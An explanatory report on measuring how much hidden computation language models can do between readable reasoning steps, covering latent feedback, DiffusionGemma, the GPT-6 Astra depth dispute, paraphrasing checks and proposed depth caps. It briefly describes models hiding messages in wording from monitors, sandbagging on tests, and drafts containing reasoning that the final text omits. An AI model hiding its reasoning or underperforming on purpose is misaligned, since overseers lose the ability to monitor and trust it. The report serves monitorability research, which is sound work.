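They add that training must not send gradients back through the tokens, although they think the other conditions already imply this. Coconut does not meet the conditions because it outputs hidden states as well as words. A model that reasons in newly invented tokens does not meet them either, even though the tokens are discrete.

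The condition about other kinds of data closes a loophole. A developer could insert a natural language autoencoder between runs to turn every hidden state into text and back. If the text were detailed enough to restore the state almost exactly, the model would still be passing hidden states from run to run. The text would serve to store the state, and the ordinary meanings of its words might have little to do with the model's reasoning.

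Ordinary post-training never changes NLS depth, even if it makes the reasoning illegible. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately, so that a developer can work out the figure before training starts. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and S tokens of text, they give the approximation

NLS depth ≈ L(4⌈log₂d⌉ + ⌈log₂S⌉ + 17).

Most of the depth comes from summing long lists of numbers in matrix multiplications, which is why the width appears as a logarithm. The 17 covers smaller contributions to the depth, assuming attention heads with 128 dimensions and feedforward layers four times as wide as the residual stream.

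Take a hypothetical model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 (2¹³) and 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens of text:

| Configuration | Calculation | NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| One pass per token | 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) | 5,160 |
| All layers looped twice | 2 × 5,160 | 10,320 |
| 1,000 latent reasoning steps | 1,000 × 5,160 | 5,160,000 |

Doubling the text length would add 60 to the first figure, and doubling the width would add 240, so ordinary scaling increases depth slowly. Sheffield and colleagues estimate from trends in open models and training compute that depth grows about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Among open models with written reasoning, they found none above 17,000.

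These figures can't be compared with Brown-Cohen and colleagues' because the two measures use different gates. An NLS gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. For example, ReLU(a₁w₁ + a₂w₂), where the weights are fixed, takes three steps in the earlier measure (multiply, add, apply the ReLU) but only one NLS gate. The small network above has a single input and a single output, so one NLS gate could replace it, reducing its depth from 9 to 1. For Gemma 3 1B, Sheffield and colleagues calculate a bound of 1,954, compared with 4,490 in the earlier paper. The model is the same, so the difference doesn't reflect its ability to reason. Only ratios between models within one measure are informative.

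### Full-bandwidth transformers

Researchers have already trained language models with the kind of feedback that produces the very large figures. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, combine the last token's vector e with the final hidden state h that produced it:

next input = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e),

where W_H and W_G are learned matrices, σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The hidden state supplies the content, and the token determines how much of each entry gets through. If an entry of W_H h is 2.0 and the token's gate for it is 0.25, the next run starts with 0.5 in that position.

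Their one-billion-parameter models matched or approached ordinary transformers trained on about 1.5 times as much text. Generating a token required less than 1% more computation. The models also wrote shorter reasoning, although Raschka notes that this effect disappeared after instruction tuning. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) extends the design by also feeding back the outputs of individual sublayers.

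Feedback could be especially useful on problems that require exploring alternatives. According to *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), earlier theoretical work showed that a two-layer transformer can keep many routes through a graph in a hidden state at once, while a model that writes down one route at a time needs quadratically more steps.

Wang and colleagues are right that feedback adds no asymptotic depth when the model generates text, and Sheffield and colleagues are also right to use this design as a leading example of high NLS depth. Any transformer needs 1,000 runs in sequence to write 1,000 tokens, so feedback doesn't change the total depth. But in an ordinary transformer, every path from the top of one run to the bottom of the next passes through a written token. Feedback adds a second path that bypasses the token, so the longest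 path that avoids text grows from one run to 1,000.

The trained models may use little of that path. During training, Wang and colleagues process a whole text in several passes, and each pass after the first uses hidden states from the previous one. Three passes allow a chain of two feedback steps. Further passes hardly changed the hidden states or the prediction error, and *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) also reports that two or three passes come close to the fixed point. Short chains therefore seem to provide nearly all the benefit on ordinary text, though reinforcement learning on long problems might still teach a model to use longer chains.

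### DiffusionGemma

How much computation a model does between readable steps can depend heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, an open model from Google DeepMind, is an example. It generates text in blocks of 256 tokens, starting from random tokens and revising the whole block up to 48 times. Each step passes on a draft of the text and one vector for each position. The vector is an average of token vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities. If the model gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, the vector is 0.6 times the one for "cat" plus 0.4 times the one for "dog". The vector can therefore carry alternatives that the draft doesn't show.

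*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives two bounds on the model's opaque serial depth. If the drafts and vectors count as unreadable, the bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model with the same base architecture. If they count as readable, it is 23,571, or 1.1 times. The higher bound assumes that DiffusionGemma runs all 48 steps, but it usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce the ratio to roughly ten.

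The researchers then tested whether the vectors carried anything beyond a few likely words. They kept only the tokens with a probability above 3% and replaced the rest with a uniform background. The model did as well as before on programming, mathematics and science tests. Even at the first steps, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled a word in the final text within ten positions. So the vectors seem to contain mostly guesses about the coming text. This may be partly because each vector is built from ordinary token vectors, so the result might not hold for a design that passes on raw hidden states.

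Drafts can still contain reasoning that the final text omits. In one test, the model had to continue a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". A monitor that read only the finished text would miss this step. The ratio of 1.1 therefore assumes that the monitor also reads the intermediate states, which would require more computation.

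Engels and colleagues also tested how well a monitor could infer facts about a model's reasoning from its chain of thought and answer. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 scored similarly. However, the answers covered many blocks, which DiffusionGemma writes in order like an ordinary language model. Hidden reasoning within one block could be harder to detect than these scores suggest.

Sheffield and colleagues classify DiffusionGemma as having high NLS depth despite these results, because pre-training never gave the mixed vectors a clear human meaning. They also doubt that interpreting such vectors will work as well in larger models. Their rule can be applied before training but can't incorporate results from experiments on the finished model.

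The same calculations suggest that mixture-of-experts models are not always shallower than dense ones. Engels and colleagues obtained 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, and 13,750 for the larger, dense Gemma 4 31B, both at the same text length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had suggested that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower, after their program gave 4,096 for one such design and 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B, but the 4,096 figure was for only 512 tokens of text.

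### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

About two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, The Information reported that the model used "recurrent depth", another name for looping. Some readers concluded that OpenAI had built a model that could hide its reasoning. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that Astra is looped, and in November Sheffield and colleagues could still cite only press reports for the claim.

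In a statement that Raschka quotes, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to what he called "confused reporting" by saying that the depth of the computation graph for the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The blog Astral Codex Ten explains why depth matters more than looping itself. If an AI needs 1,000 layers of work to devise a harmful plan, the value of monitoring its text depends on how many of those layers it can use before writing, whether or not they are looped.

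Pachocki's statement is compatible with looping, since running every layer twice doubles the depth, but also with a plain model that has more layers. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't turn the ratio into a number. They would also need to know how OpenAI counts depth. A figure for a single token would be the same with or without feedback from earlier tokens, although the press reports describe looping over layers, not this kind of feedback.

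In Astra's system card, a safety report on the model, OpenAI says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The decline is mostly associated with shorter and less informative reasoning. Raschka doubts that looping is the cause, since more capable models often make fewer mistakes and need less text. He points out that the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and that nobody treats this as evidence that Sol hides its reasoning.

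Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear but think greater depth may have contributed significantly. OpenAI's earlier models might have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as the model it replaced and still fit Pachocki's statement. Pachocki says that monitoring is becoming less reliable for reasons that don't depend on architecture. The clearest test would be to train looped and plain versions of a model in the same way and compare how well a monitor reads them, but outsiders can't do this for Astra.

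### What a depth limit leaves open

Opaque serial depth puts an upper bound on the serial computation a network could do between readable steps, but doesn't show what the network does there. The language models that Csordás and colleagues tested made little use of their later layers, and Huginn gained little from extra passes on arithmetic. A low bound is therefore more informative than a high one, because it rules out long hidden sequences of computation, whereas a high bound shows only that the architecture allows them.

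Even a low bound leaves room for some hidden reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 within its layers, and a model can consider many short ideas in parallel. Nobody knows how many sequential steps a harmful plan requires, so no bound is obviously low enough to make a model safe.

Text can also mislead when depth is low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a transformer could in principle hide messages in its wording that no monitor could detect. But they report that models that needed written reasoning to solve a task had difficulty hiding that reasoning from a monitor, although training models specifically to hide it would probably succeed eventually.

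One check is to paraphrase the model's reasoning after each step. If the model still solves the task, it probably doesn't depend on a code hidden in the exact wording. Sheffield and colleagues caution that a model could still use such a code on rare, important occasions. They also caution that paraphrasing only occasionally would let the model finish a hidden calculation between paraphrases and then state the result in plain words.

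A large figure can also come from harmless arithmetic. DeepSeek-V4-Pro balances a small table of numbers twice in each of its 61 layers by repeating a simple normalisation many times. Each use adds about 100 steps, for a total of about 12,200. The calculation takes only 16 numbers as input and has no learned weights, so it can't contain a plan. Sheffield and colleagues say that counting these steps is a flaw in their definition. They are less willing to dismiss the high figure for Kimi-K3, because its Kimi Delta Attention layers carry learned information along the text.

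Shared memory can cause the opposite error, making a looped model look much shallower than it is. The usual calculation multiplies the depth of one pass by the number of passes, which is correct if each pass stores its own keys and values for attention. But suppose a two-pass model keeps a single store that the second pass writes to. A later token can then read the result of an earlier token's second pass during its own first pass, process it through another full pass, and store the new result. Each token could extend the unreadable chain by one pass. In the hypothetical 60-layer model, 1,000 tokens would add about 5.16 million steps, as many as 1,000 steps of latent reasoning would add.

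Geiping and colleagues proposed sharing the store between passes, but Sheffield and colleagues warn that this would make depth grow in proportion to the length of the text. GLM-5.4 shares stored vectors only for distant text. If its first pass writes those vectors, sharing them opens no new downward path. If its second pass writes them, depth could still grow, but more slowly. For example, if sharing began 1,000 tokens back, depth could grow by at most one pass per 1,000 tokens.

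NLS depth also does not fully measure the effect of letting agents exchange hidden states directly. If each agent already reasons in hidden states for a long time, this exchange might barely increase the longest path, but it could connect thousands of agents in one unreadable system. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total computation in such a system.

### Testing reasoning without text

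Researchers can also directly measure how hard a task a model can complete without a chain of thought by asking it to answer immediately. *Think Fast* (2026), by Gould and colleagues, estimates the length of tasks that frontier models can complete this way, measured by how long the tasks take people.

Such tests are more useful to a monitor's designer because they measure what a model can do rather than what its depth would allow. They can also detect progress that measuring depth would miss. Engels and colleagues cite evidence that recent models can link several remembered facts in a single run and complete longer tasks without written reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open models has grown little in recent years. The two findings mostly concern different models, but they suggest that training can teach a network to do more with the layers it has. Some models also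 do better at mathematics when the prompt includes meaningless filler tokens, which allow more parallel computation without making any single run deeper.

The results depend heavily on how researchers run the test. A model may not use its full ability when it has to answer immediately, or may deliberately do badly. Fine-tuning it on similar tasks could bring out that ability, but could also teach it new skills. A developer can run these tests only after training the model, whereas depth can inform the decision to train it. They could use depth to spot a risky design, then test the finished model directly to find out how much it can do with that depth.

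### Disclosing or capping depth

In September 2026, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* called on AI companies to share evidence about how architecture and training affect monitoring. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies report NLS depth alongside direct measurements. A company that keeps its architecture secret could publish the ratio of its model's NLS depth to an open model's, and search equally hard for shortcuts in both. Pachocki's comparison gives a ratio to GPT-4, whose own depth is secret.

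They also suggest that companies disclose when they train a model on the outputs of a much deeper one. The new model would have low depth itself, but it might learn skills it could not have developed while a monitor read its reasoning, such as hiding messages in text.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers, all else being equal, to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning until interpretability methods provide similar insight. The AI safety commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks laws may be necessary to prevent a race between laboratories, according to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish report based on TechCrunch's coverage of Astra. The Information reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also discussed the technique.

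A law could cap NLS depth. If the limit were 20,000, the hypothetical 60-layer model could run its layers three times per token, for a depth of 15,480, but not four times, for a depth of 20,640. Latent reasoning over hundreds of steps would far exceed the limit, so the exact value would hardly matter there. It would matter a great deal for looped models, as would disputes about details such as DeepSeek's normalisation.

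The main objection to a cap is that developers who accept it give up the gains from latent feedback and looping, while rivals who don't accept it keep them. The gains from latent feedback are comparable to those from training on 50% more text, and looping may also save training computation, as *SMELT* estimated. If the agreement later collapsed, developers might adopt the banned designs all at once, at large scale and with little experience of monitoring them. A cap also wouldn't stop reinforcement learning from making written reasoning less informative.

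Some people would prefer that developers commit to keeping a model's reasoning readable enough to pass agreed tests, whatever architecture they choose. Such a rule could allow DiffusionGemma, which did about as well as its ordinary counterpart in monitoring tests, while a cap on NLS depth could exclude it. But in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online discussion about reasoning in hidden vectors, one participant argues that relying on monitoring tests alone would overestimate safety. The participant suggests adding a limit on architecture, which would reduce the pressure on the tests and give interpretability researchers more time. A limit on architecture also applies before training. If a model fails the tests afterwards, its developer has already paid for it and has a strong reason to use it anyway.
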